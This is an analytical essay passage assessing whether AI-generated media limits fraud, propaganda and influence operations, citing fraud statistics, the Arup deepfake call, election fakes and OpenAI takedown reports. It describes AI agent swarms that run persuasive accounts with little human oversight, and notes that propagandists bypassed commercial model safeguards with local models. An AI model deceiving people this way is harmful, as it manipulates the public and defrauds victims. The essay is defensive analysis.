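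Generated footage of atrocities can also help people deny real ones. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) discusses the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, and argues that generative AI allows every side in a war to cast lasting doubt on documented events. Miscaptioned pictures can create some doubt too, since people can dismiss real footage as old. But a claim that footage is AI-generated is harder to disprove than a claim that it is old, which fails if nobody can produce an earlier copy.

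Spectacular fakes may also gradually make real footage less useful to campaigns. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) suggests that such fakes raise expectations of what suffering and destruction should look like, so that authentic pictures seem unimpressive. If that happens, an old recording of a modest fire will lose some of its value as a substitute for generated footage. The paper's study of 15 creators and 15 viewers was about disclosing AI use and didn't test this effect.

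### Changing the claim to fit the footage

Campaigns for mass persuasion can also choose a different claim. A pro-Iranian account that couldn't find a picture of a downed Israeli F-35 could post one of a burning building instead and still suggest that Iran was winning. So a campaign can lose little even when no real footage can replace a particular scene. This is the best reason to accept the premise for campaigns that promote a general impression, such as that a war is going well or that migrants are dangerous. They can start from whatever footage exists and write the story around it.

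Real footage is less useful when a specific claim matters more than the general impression. The videos of the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire led Trump to call his generals, which footage of an unnamed burning ship would probably not have done. Sometimes the claim is already fixed, as when a government has announced that it destroyed a certain radar and needs a picture by the evening. In such cases an edited image is usually the best substitute for a generated one, but a generator is faster and doesn't require an editor.

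For mass persuasion, real footage can replace generated footage of generic scenes, and mostly also of scenes that an editor can build from real material. It is a weaker substitute for detailed scenes that no camera recorded, especially if the campaign needs many of them. It may not work at all when the deception depends on a named person saying something they never said.

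## Impersonation and fraud, where no real recording will do

The strongest counterexamples to the premise that real or edited material would have served campaigns about as well as synthetic media are deceptions that need a particular person to appear to say particular words or answer questions live, and those that need a person who doesn't exist. A campaign can pass off footage of an old fire as new because few viewers can tell the difference. But a finance clerk may know the company director's voice well, and there is no real recording of the director ordering today's secret transfer.

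Without any recording, a fraudster can still pose as the director in an email, or break into the director's real account and write from there. Whether synthetic media is the binding constraint depends on how well these older methods work.

### The steps of an impersonation fraud

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam until joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts. Everyone else on the call was fake. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the fakes in advance from public footage and the employee had hardly interacted with the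 fake participants.

Such a fraud has six steps, and synthetic media matters mainly at one of them:

| Step | What the fraudster needs | What synthetic media adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Knowledge of who can make or approve payments | Nothing |
| Pretext | A believable reason for haste or secrecy | Nothing |
| Contact | A phone number, forged sender address or hacked account | Sometimes a face for a false profile |
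| The fake | Samples of someone's voice or face | A voice or video that the victim recognises |
| Payment | A victim with authority to pay and a bank that lets the money through | Nothing directly |
| Cash-out | Accounts in other names and a quick way to move the money on | Sometimes a false face or document for opening an account |

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, describes how fraudsters research victims using details from earlier scams, social media and data breaches. To pose as a chief executive, they break into the company's email system or forge the sender's address, then ask the finance team for an urgent payment. To pose as a bank, they ring or text to say that the victim's money is in danger and must go to a "safe account", which the fraudsters control. They can do all of this without a generated voice or picture.

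Generators may also help criminals cash out, because some banks check a new customer's face through a phone camera. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, wrote in a foreword to the report that criminals use deepfakes to open accounts. They gave no figure for how often this happens.

A fraud fails if any step fails, so even a perfect fake voice is useless if the bank stops the payment. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about generated images used as evidence. A fake screenshot of a payment costs a company money only if its accounts staff trust it and don't look up the transaction.

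At Arup, the fake call was probably essential. The employee had already doubted the written message, and faking a video meeting with several familiar colleagues would have been nearly impossible before AI generators. A message from the financial officer's real account might also have worked, but this can't be tested. The fraudsters also needed an employee who could send millions without a second approval and five accounts to receive the money.

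### What "AI-related" losses include

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the latest full-year American figures. IC3, the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It marked 22,364 of them as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the total.

| Type of crime | All losses in 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
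|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if the information in it refers to AI. The label misses victims who never realised they had heard a cloned voice, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI was involved. But the label also covers AI-written messages, and it would cover a complaint about a fraudulent "AI trading bot" that used no AI. The FBI didn't record the label in 2023 or 2024, so the data can't yet show a trend.

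Business email compromise, fake support and government impersonation all depend on posing as a company or an official. Together they cost victims $6 billion, of which about 1% was AI-related. If victims recognised only one AI case in ten, the true share would still be about 10%. Even 10% would overstate the harm AI added, because some of those frauds would have succeeded without it.

Investment fraud makes up $632 million, or 71%, of AI-related losses. According to the FBI, scammers running these schemes use AI to hold thousands of different written conversations and to fake endorsements by celebrities and executives. The figures don't separate the two uses, so the $632 million doesn't measure the damage from synthetic media.

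AI-related complaints of business email compromise had an average loss of about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all such complaints. Cloned voices might help fraudsters get larger payments. But there were only 135 AI-related complaints, so a few large losses could account for the difference, and companies that lose more probably investigate more thoroughly. AI-related complaints about fake support had a lower average loss than other complaints of that kind.

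The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, counts a broader category of imposter scams. Reported losses were $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 level (FTC, 2026). Business impersonators took almost $1 billion of this and government impersonators about $920 million. The agency doesn't say how much involved AI. Its total also can't be added to the FBI's, because a victim can report the same loss to both.

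### Fraud without fakes

Many of these scams don't need synthetic media. Reports of government imposters rose by 40% in 2025, which the FTC attributes partly to text messages demanding unpaid road tolls. Some of the costliest scams begin with a fake security alert, often from a bank. A victim who then speaks to a supposed bank employee has never heard the real employee's voice, so any confident caller will do. Voice cloning can help a scammer who lacks the right accent or wants to automate the calls, but ordinary callers can succeed without it.

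Voice cloning matters more when the victim knows the voice. In a "distress" scam, the caller poses as a relative in trouble. The FBI, in its chapter on AI, puts losses from these scams at just over $5 million. The scams are older than voice cloning. Without it, a caller can sob, blame a bad line or pretend to be a lawyer or police officer speaking for the relative. Cloning should make the call more convincing, but the loss figures don't show by how much.

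A hacked email account can be better than a cloned voice for defrauding a company. The message comes from the right address, and the fraudster can read earlier correspondence to learn who pays whom and when. Neither method works if the employee checks the request by calling the director on a known number.

British data allow a rough test of whether a shortage of convincing voices held impersonation fraud back. Voice cloning became much cheaper and better between 2021 and 2025. Over the same period, according to UK Finance, losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million to £55.5 million, and losses to fake chief executives fell from £12.7 million to £5.6 million. If voices had been the binding constraint and nothing else had changed, losses should have risen.

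UK Finance thinks public campaigns and warnings during payments probably reduced bank and police impersonation, and these measures could have outweighed a real benefit to fraudsters from voice cloning. The figures also leave out failed attempts, and BioCatch counted 62% more scam attempts of all kinds at nine British financial institutions in 2025. Still, the fall is hard to reconcile with a forecast in which better synthetic voices alone drive up losses.

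Frauds that began by phone or text show a similar pattern. In 2022 they accounted for 45% of losses from payments that victims were tricked into making, but by 2025 that share had fallen to 28%. This evidence is weaker, because the share of losses with no known origin rose from 4% to 24%.

The decline in impersonation may have stopped. Lloyds (2026), one of Britain's largest banks, reported 18% more bank and police impersonation scams in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It also reported that cases of all impersonation scams among its customers fell by 3% over the year to June, while the average loss rose by 10% to £3,516. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reported that national losses from payments victims were tricked into making rose by 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026. That total includes purchase and investment scams, so it doesn't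 show whether impersonation rose too.

The growth in 2025 was in scams where the victim trusts the recipient. Losses to investment scams rose 40% to £221.5 million, and losses to romance scams rose 23% to £39.2 million. Banks can warn customers when a payment is going to the wrong person, but this does little when the customer believes in the investment. Fake celebrity endorsements may have contributed to the growth, but UK Finance has no AI category that could confirm it.

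American fraudsters also put a lot of effort into collecting the money. The FBI counted about 725 complaints in 2025 about scams that used couriers to pick up gold or cash. Losses totaled $312 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. Sending a courier is slow and exposes the gang to arrest, so the fact that gangs do it suggests they find it harder to get money past the banks than to sound convincing.

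### Live answers and false identities

A prerecorded fake fails if the victim asks an unexpected question. The Arup fraudsters apparently avoided this by keeping interaction to a minimum, but an impostor in a job interview can't. The FBI describes online interviews in which applicants seem to use altered or cloned voices. Their lips don't match their speech, and sometimes a cough can be heard but not seen. AI-related employment scams cost victims almost $13 million in 2025. That figure is a poor measure of the damage from false applicants, because they usually want access to a company's computer network.

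An older way to fake a job interview is to send a stand-in, in person or on camera. That works if the employer has no picture of the applicant. If the applicant is using a stolen identity and the employer checks the face against a passport, the stand-in has to look like the passport's owner. A live face swap lets anyone take on the owner's face, though current fakes evidently have flaws that some interviewers notice. False applicants are therefore one of the clearest cases where better generators could still add harm.

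Opening a bank account under a false name is similarly difficult, but criminals can use a real person's details. Cifas, a British non-profit that runs the National Fraud Database, recorded nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud in the first half of 2026, 9% more than a year earlier. Cases that used the victim's real address rose by 12%, while filings about false identities fell by 35%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026). This suggests that criminals rely more on stolen identities than on invented ones. Filings could also have fallen because invented identities have become too convincing for banks to notice, and Cifas says its intelligence points to growing concern about them.

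### Invented experts

"Dr. Isabela Navarro", who recommends honey for testosterone on YouTube, is AI-generated, so there is no real footage of her to reuse. When Science Feedback examined her channel, it had 27,800 subscribers and was earning advertising revenue. The video had no disclosure that she was synthetic.

An actor in a white coat could have made the same claim, but perhaps not at a profit. If YouTube paid the channel $2 per thousand views, the video's 61,700 views would have earned about $123, which wouldn't cover an actor, a studio and an editor. With a generator, a channel like this can make money from many videos that each earn very little, much as the hypothetical swindler could profit from a $1 clip but not from a $500 one.

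The channel's owner could also have worn the white coat. That would have been free, but it would have linked a real face to a false medical qualification, and the owner might not have looked or sound like a doctor. A genuine doctor who made the claim would have risked a complaint to the medical regulator. The lack of synthetic media was therefore probably a binding constraint on cheap, anonymous channels with a convincing human presenter, until generators removed it. It didn't constrain health misinformation as a whole in the same way, since influencers and websites had long promoted honey and other remedies under their own names.

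It also used to be difficult to keep an invented person consistent across images. Scammers often built false profiles from stolen photographs of a real person, which a reverse image search can expose. Google's Nano Banana Pro can keep up to five characters consistent across images, according to Wu and colleagues, so an invented doctor can appear in a clinic, at a conference and with the same colleagues. They point out that consistency across such pictures is weak evidence that any of them is real. But a video generator that makes Dr. Navarro's skin look slightly more natural would probably add little, because viewers who accept her advice already believe she is a doctor.

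### Fabricated political speech

In an audio recording that spread two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. It appeared during a legal pause in campaigning, which made it harder to rebut. Šimečka's party came second with about 18% of the vote, behind Robert Fico's Smer with about 23%.

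The recording's effect on the election is unknown, though many commentators have since cited it as a deepfake that swung the result. Smer had led many of the polls during the campaign, and the result doesn't show how people would have voted without the recording. Estimating the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and didn't hear it. Counting plays wouldn't be enough, because people who sought out the recording may already have disliked Šimečka.

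No genuine recording could have replaced this one. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their review of 78 cases that a skilled mimic could have produced political fakes of this kind. A mimic might have produced this one too, but would have needed to do two voices or find an accomplice. A forged transcript might have worked nearly as well, since invented scandals deceived about as many people in text as in audio in an experiment by Barari and colleagues. Voice cloning made the fake easier to produce, but the timing may have mattered more than the quality of the voices.

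Three years later, generated speech was an ordinary part of American campaigning. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted 220 campaign videos with some AI-generated content up to 11 October 2026. Campaigns and outside groups had spent over $137 million on them. In 2024, the project had detected less than $50,000 of such spending. More than 70% of the videos didn't disclose that they contained AI-generated content (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

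The average is about $620,000 per video. Most of that presumably paid for showing the videos, since generating one costs very little. A campaign that spends so much on distribution could afford actors and editors, so synthetic media is mostly a convenience for these advertisers. Price doesn't seem to explain who adopted it, either. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the videos and 88% of the spending, although Democrats could buy the same tools. Travis Ridout, the project's co-director, attributed the difference to Republicans' more favourable view of AI and said that campaigns worry about how their own voters will react.

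The count includes videos that used AI for a stock shot, such as a handshake, as well as videos that put words into an opponent's mouth, so the lack of disclosure doesn't mean that 70% of the videos were deceptive. Advertisements about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, show how much the second kind can vary.

Citizens for Sanity, a conservative non-profit, posted six AI-generated advertisements mocking Talarico. In one, viewed millions of times, a lifelike Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a parody about transgender children. Another, described in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), shows him as a dishevelled street preacher with a sign that reads "God is nonbinary". Few viewers would take the song for a real performance, so it is a dramatisation, but it can still mislead them about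 his views. Viewers could more easily mistake the preacher ad for real footage, because a politician could conceivably have given a street sermon.

The most deceptive of these examples, from Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed a realistic synthetic Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and talking about God and gender. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, more precisely describes it as a combination of Talarico's real remarks, some reworded or taken out of context. The crayon signals mockery, but a viewer could reasonably have believed that he gave the speech in those words.

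Talarico's own statements were a good substitute for the deepfake. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes on their own, because voters of both parties distrust AI. An editor could also have cut real clips together. Weikmann and colleagues' experiment suggests that such an edit could have misled voters about as well as the deepfake, though it might have hurt Talarico's reputation less.

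Spending and view counts don't measure whether any of these advertisements changed votes. Ridout thinks the advertisements may influence people who know they are looking at AI. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that a bad impression of a politician can persist after viewers recognise a fake. Both explanations are plausible, but they aren't measurements. To measure what the generator added, researchers would have to show some voters Paxton's advertisement and others the same attack with real clips or an actor, then compare how they voted. A comparison with voters who saw no advertisement would mix the effect of the generator with that of the attack.

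### Where synthetic media binds

| Type of campaign | Best alternative | Role of synthetic media |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a bank or government office | A script and an unfamiliar caller | Convenience |
| Posing as an executive in writing | A hacked or forged email account | Convenience |
| Reassuring a doubtful employee by video | A hacked account or a voice mimic | Bound until it became cheap, and may still bind for live calls |
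| Passing a live interview under a stolen identity | A stand-in who resembles the person | Probably still binds |
| Running a cheap channel with an invented expert | The owner in costume | Bound until it became cheap |
| Releasing a politician's "secret" recording | A mimic or forged transcript | Mostly a convenience |
| Attacking a candidate in paid advertisements | Actors, real quotes or edited clips | Convenience |

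Better generators could matter most in live impersonation, because today's fakes still struggle with interruptions, coughs and unexpected questions. Live cases also have the least evidence, since successful impostors rarely disclose what they did and many companies keep such losses quiet.

Deepfake frauds may be few and still costly. Arup lost about $25 million, nearly as much as the $30 million the FBI recorded for all AI-related business email compromise in 2025. Two more frauds of that size would have more than doubled the FBI's total while barely changing the number of complaints.

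## Reach, accounts and audience demand as limits

A fraudster needs one victim, but a campaign to change public opinion needs an audience, which a media generator cannot produce from a prompt. The premise about other inputs is that campaigns run short of accounts, reach and willing listeners long before they run short of images.

### The argument from demand

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) respond to fears that generative AI will make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader.

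They argue that more misinformation would lead to more consumption only if there is too little of it now or if people want some that they can't find. They see no evidence of either. The average internet user consumes very little misinformation, even though it is free and good journalism is often behind a paywall. A small, very active group consumes most of it. Its members have no special access, but they tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are equally easy to find online everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. People's attention is also limited, so most additional misinformation would go unseen.

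On quality, Simon and colleagues point out that Photoshop could already make a fake look real, and that some producers may prefer a rough look because it seems more authentic. Reliable publishers can use AI to improve their work too. Misinformation is so rare that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. The reasoning can be written as a condition. If misinformation is a share m of what people read and gains x% in appeal, while reliable content is a share r and gains y%, misinformation comes out ahead only if

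x × m > y × r, or x/y > r/m

A ratio r/m of 20 to 100 means that misinformation makes up between about 1% and 5% of the total.

A language model can write a different message for every voter, but it doesn't improve the advertising systems that deliver the messages. Simon and colleagues consider the bottleneck to be the cost of reaching people, not the cost of content. They add that targeted political advertising has small effects at best.

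The estimate of 20 to 100 depends on what counts as the total. Science Feedback's figures for TikTok imply that about 19% of the posts people saw on health, migration and similar topics were misinformation and 24% were credible, so the ratio of credible posts to misinformation was only 1.3. The sample covers only contentious topics, so this ratio doesn't describe everything people watch. But a false video about vaccines competes mainly with other videos about vaccines, so a fairly small advantage from AI could matter there.

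Demand can also briefly exceed supply. In the hours after a missile strike, millions of people look for footage and very little genuine footage exists. This is the kind of unmet demand that Simon and colleagues doubted, although old clips can meet it as well as generated ones can.

They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies, and they set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots could befriend people on social media and then feed them misinformation. Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* after the 2024 elections and concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed generative AI. This supports the original argument, but the elections predate the video generators of late 2025.

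### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations who later joined OpenAI, devised the Breakout Scale in 2020 to rate how far an operation's content has spread. He explains it in an essay in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022). The scale is based on how many communities see the content and on how many platforms. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. Platforms include traditional media and statements by celebrities.

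| Category | How far the content has spread | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that only retweet one another |
| 2 | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation whose posts influencers in four places picked up in late 2020 |
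| 4 | Uncritical reports in mainstream media | A 2017 Los Angeles Times article that included two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | Repetition by celebrities or leading politicians | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group a fake organisation |
| 6 | A policy response or violence, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by the Indian Chronicles operation |

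Secondary Infektion shows that volume can matter little. The operation used hundreds of forums but normally stayed in Category 2. It jumped to Category 5 when Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presented leaked documents that it had planted online.

The scale measures only potential impact, because people who see a message may ignore it. It also counts communities rather than people, so a partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers can be in Category 1, while an article on a small news site can put an operation in Category 4. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* considers the scale suitable for operations that try to go viral but limited for others. The video call that cost Arup $25 million had an audience of one employee and would rank at the bottom of the scale.

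### Who saw the Russian accounts in 2016

Before the 2016 US presidential election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had plenty of posts and fake accounts to publish them. Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Communications*, examined whom it reached on Twitter. They surveyed about 1,500 Americans several times during 2016 and matched their answers to posts from the accounts each respondent followed, including retweets.

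In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from Russian influence accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Because 10% of users accounted for 98% of the exposures, most could have seen far fewer than four a day. People who called themselves strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents were.

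The agency mostly reached people who already supported the candidate it favoured, which may be why Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. It lacked access to undecided voters, so doubling its output would largely have sent more posts to the same people.

However, a survey of this size can't rule out small effects, which could matter in a close election. The study also covers only the troll accounts on one platform, not Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails, which reached the public through ordinary news coverage.

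### Misleading accounts with a large following

Many accounts that regularly post false claims are run by people with real audiences. Science Feedback compared such accounts with credible sources in October 2025. It classed an account as low-credibility if it had shared at least two false or misleading posts, or if fact-checkers already knew it as a frequent source of misinformation. High-credibility accounts were mostly news organisations and scientific institutions. The remaining accounts mainly posted opinion.

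| Platform | Average followers: low-credibility | Average followers: high-credibility | Interactions*: low-credibility | Interactions*: high-credibility | Interactions*: remaining group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 115,000 | 1,029,000 | 11.9 | 1.3 | 18.1 |
| YouTube | 440,000 | 1,546,000 | 8.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Facebook | 208,000 | 926,000 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Instagram | 116,000 | 557,000 | 13.3 | 4.3 | 16.8 |
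| TikTok | 117,000 | 893,000 | 27.0 | 12.7 | 38.2 |

*Likes, comments and shares per post for every 1,000 followers.

For the same number of followers, low-credibility accounts got about ten times as much engagement as high-credibility ones on X and 11 times as much on YouTube, but they had far fewer followers. Multiplying average engagement per follower by average follower count gives a rough estimate of the engagement with a typical post. On X, the two groups are about equal, at 1,300 to 1,400 interactions. On YouTube, low-credibility channels get about three times as much engagement as high-credibility ones, while on TikTok they get much less.

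The advantage on X may have little to do with falsehood. The opinion accounts did even better there, which suggests that news organisations get few reactions for their size. But on YouTube, low-credibility channels also got well over twice as much engagement per follower as the opinion channels. The researchers found some of the accounts by listing the 50 most viewed on each platform in each language, so the figures partly describe accounts that had already succeeded. An unknown account that starts posting falsehoods can't expect the same response.

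On X, the audiences of low-credibility accounts were also growing about 3.5 times as fast as those of high-credibility ones. The other platforms mostly showed no significant difference in growth.

Some of these accounts earn money from their audiences. Among YouTube channels that were large and active enough to qualify for a share of advertising revenue, 83 of 103 low-credibility channels (81%) appeared to receive it, compared with 90% of high-credibility channels. On Facebook, the figures were 22% and 51%, respectively. The other platforms didn't provide enough information to tell.

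These findings partly support Simon and colleagues, since they show that people want misleading content and that existing creators already supply it. But they weaken the general claim that reach is the binding constraint. A YouTube channel with 440,000 followers and advertising income already has reach. If its next video would do about as well as its last, the channel is limited by how many videos it can make, and a cheap video generator would help. The figures don't show whether the next video would do as well, because they are averages over existing posts, and a second video on the same day might only divide the same viewers' attention.

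### Legal risk, reputation and social context

*Generative Propaganda* disputes the idea that quality, cost or distribution explains why political deepfakes were rare in 2024. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people for the study, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India. The Taiwanese interviewees worked against disinformation, for example as fact-checkers or officials. The Indian group also included people who made content, such as influencers and political consultants.

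Skilled people avoided the safeguards of commercial models by running freely available ones on their own computers. Well-funded campaigns could also get around limits on distribution by hiring influencers, paying content farms or messaging voters directly on encrypted apps.

Indian creators were more worried about the law and their reputations. After a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal, the founder of one synthetic media company stopped making deepfakes for a time and later added a visible watermark to his work. The owner of a successful Instagram page said that nobody would hire him again if they caught him doing something shady. Indian fact-checkers noticed that people used the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs less after it began charging $1 a month. The price was trivial, but paying it linked a clone to an identifiable payment account.

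Social context was another obstacle, because a fabrication has to fit what people already find plausible and what they are paying attention to. The head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center knew that a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party was fake because a real endorsement would have been in the international news. Daepp and colleagues think this constraint is why deepfakes appeared mainly in short periods of uncertainty, such as border clashes and the media blackout before an election.

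The study makes a good case that realism wasn't the binding constraint for public figures in India, who could make lifelike fakes and often chose obvious ones. It is less convincing against the view that distribution is a bottleneck. If campaigns have to pay influencers and content farms for an audience, reach is scarce enough to have a price, and their budgets limit how much they can buy. The service they buy may also be poor. One client hired accounts to post comments for her, then discovered that they had previously posted for the party she opposed.

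Daepp and colleagues recognise that fear of prosecution or disgrace doesn't restrain foreign states and anonymous troll groups in the same way. The Indian creators also had an obvious reason to present themselves as careful, and the researchers interviewed no creators in Taiwan.

### What AI has added to output and reach

The state-backed campaigns that AI companies have exposed offer a direct test, because their operators had cheap content and didn't worry about their reputations. If content had been the binding constraint, the campaigns' reach should have grown with their output.

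At first, using AI did not bring these campaigns a large audience. In May 2024, OpenAI described five operations that had used its models, and none rated higher than Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). That August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* described a network that used ChatGPT to write articles for five websites posing as American news outlets. OpenAI found no sign that people were sharing the articles on social media, and rated the operation at the low end of Category 2.

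Newstop Africa, another outlet in OpenAI's reports, used an AI newsreader. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI (2025) found no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that news media had cited them. OpenAI had at first placed the operation in Category 3, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships" with other organisations.

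OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting accounts was probably a main cause. The posts weren't identical and nobody assigned them to accounts at random, but a difference that large within one batch is hard to explain by the quality of the generator.

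Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Their article in *PNAS Nexus* is also called *Generative propaganda*, but it is unrelated to the interview study in Taiwan and India. In September 2023, DCWeekly began using a language model to rewrite articles from elsewhere. After the change, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, Americans found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

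The operators therefore increased their output without losing quality. But participants saw the articles in a survey they had agreed to take, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people would have found the articles on their own. Doubling the number of articles would have no effect if nobody visited them.

### Seven invented journalists

An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 is the best evidence that AI can help with reach. Its operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and sent their articles to real publications. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that almost 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen small to medium outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The articles appeared more often after the war with Iran began. The operation also used ChatGPT for social media comments about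 the war.

OpenAI placed the operation in Category 4 because media outlets had published its content. One of those outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran spread anti-Israel, US disinformation to global media through fake journalists* (2026). The follower count indicates the outlet's potential audience, but not how many people read the planted articles, let alone how many changed their minds.

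The operators used ChatGPT to improve their English articles and the pitches they sent to editors. They did not need it for volume, because a hundred articles in 15 months is fewer than seven a month, or about one for each invented journalist, and a single freelance writer could have produced them. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher and one of Wack's co-authors, said the copy "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish it (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). AI may therefore have removed a shortage of fluent writers that had held the operation back.

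But the method is older than ChatGPT. OpenAI compared the seven to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist whom a Russian operation used in 2017. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that by February 2025 a Chinese operation had also placed AI-written articles in mainstream Latin American outlets. The Iranian operation of 2024 had published on its own websites and found no readers, whereas the later one reached the audiences of established outlets. That change of method probably explains more of the difference in readership than any improvement in the model, although two operations are too few to be sure.

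The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed on the same day relied even more on people. It set up a think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence local politics. The center's local employees apparently didn't know they worked for a Russian group and seem to have written most of its original content themselves. OpenAI called the center the most complex front organisation it had disrupted in two and a half years. The operators had access to a language model but still recruited staff, which suggests that they valued real local people more than extra text.

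OpenAI sees only operations that use its own models, and it can report only those it catches. A campaign with greater reach and better security could be missing from its reports. Operators also exaggerate their success, so their own figures are a poor substitute.

### Coordinated AI agents

AI could loosen these limits more if it ran the accounts as well as writing the posts. Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities, remember earlier exchanges and work towards a shared goal with little human supervision. The accounts would be harder to recognise as a network than bots that repeat the same message, because each agent writes differently and adapts to the replies it gets.

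Such a swarm could affect each limit on a campaign. Agents could maintain hundreds of believable accounts, a job that used to require a building full of employees. They could spend months earning trust in a hobby group before mentioning politics, and so reach people who would never follow a partisan page. They could also make an unpopular opinion look widely held. If people adjust their views to what others seem to think, the campaign would create some of its own demand, which Simon and colleagues considered unlikely.

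There is evidence for parts of this. An influencer in India told Daepp and colleagues that when a campaign tries to make a hashtag trend, captions from ChatGPT are varied enough to avoid the suspicion that copied ones attract. Operators still paid people to post, because labour was cheap. In an experiment the study cites, readers were more likely to believe that posts reflected a true consensus when AI had varied the wording than when the posts were copied. In Taiwan, the founder of a research organisation noticed suspicious accounts arguing in fluent Chinese on a local forum while also arguing in fluent English about American politics.

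More recent operations have automated some of the work of running accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms and manage interactions there. This is ordinary automation with AI help, well short of agents that plan a campaign together. The same report describes operators who used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage a YouTuber to criticise US policy. Like the operators behind the seven journalists, they were trying to use an audience somebody else had built.

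None of these cases shows a swarm winning a large real audience. A thousand agents that follow and praise one another remain in Category 1 until real people join in, and platforms can remove the whole network if they discover it. If several campaigns used swarms at once, they would compete for the same limited attention. Convincing evidence of greater reach would be a network of agent-run accounts that gained many more genuine followers than similar accounts run by people on the same budget.

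A swarm mostly needs text, memory and software that can operate an account. It also needs profile pictures, which current image generators already produce well. A better video generator would therefore do little to help a swarm gain an audience, though better AI agents might help a great deal.

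## AI text and conversation as means of persuasion

A campaign that reaches an audience still has to change minds. If people's resistance to new opinions is what holds campaigns back, AI might help by arguing well, even without fake images.

A chatbot persuades through argument, whereas a generated video is false evidence that works when viewers think they have seen an event. The chatbot's claims may be false, or true but selective, and it can answer objections and tailor its arguments to the person. The conversation contains no picture for a detector to examine, and fact-checkers rarely see it. Persuasive chatbots don't depend on better video generators, so they could make campaigns much more harmful even if synthetic media were not the binding constraint on any campaign.

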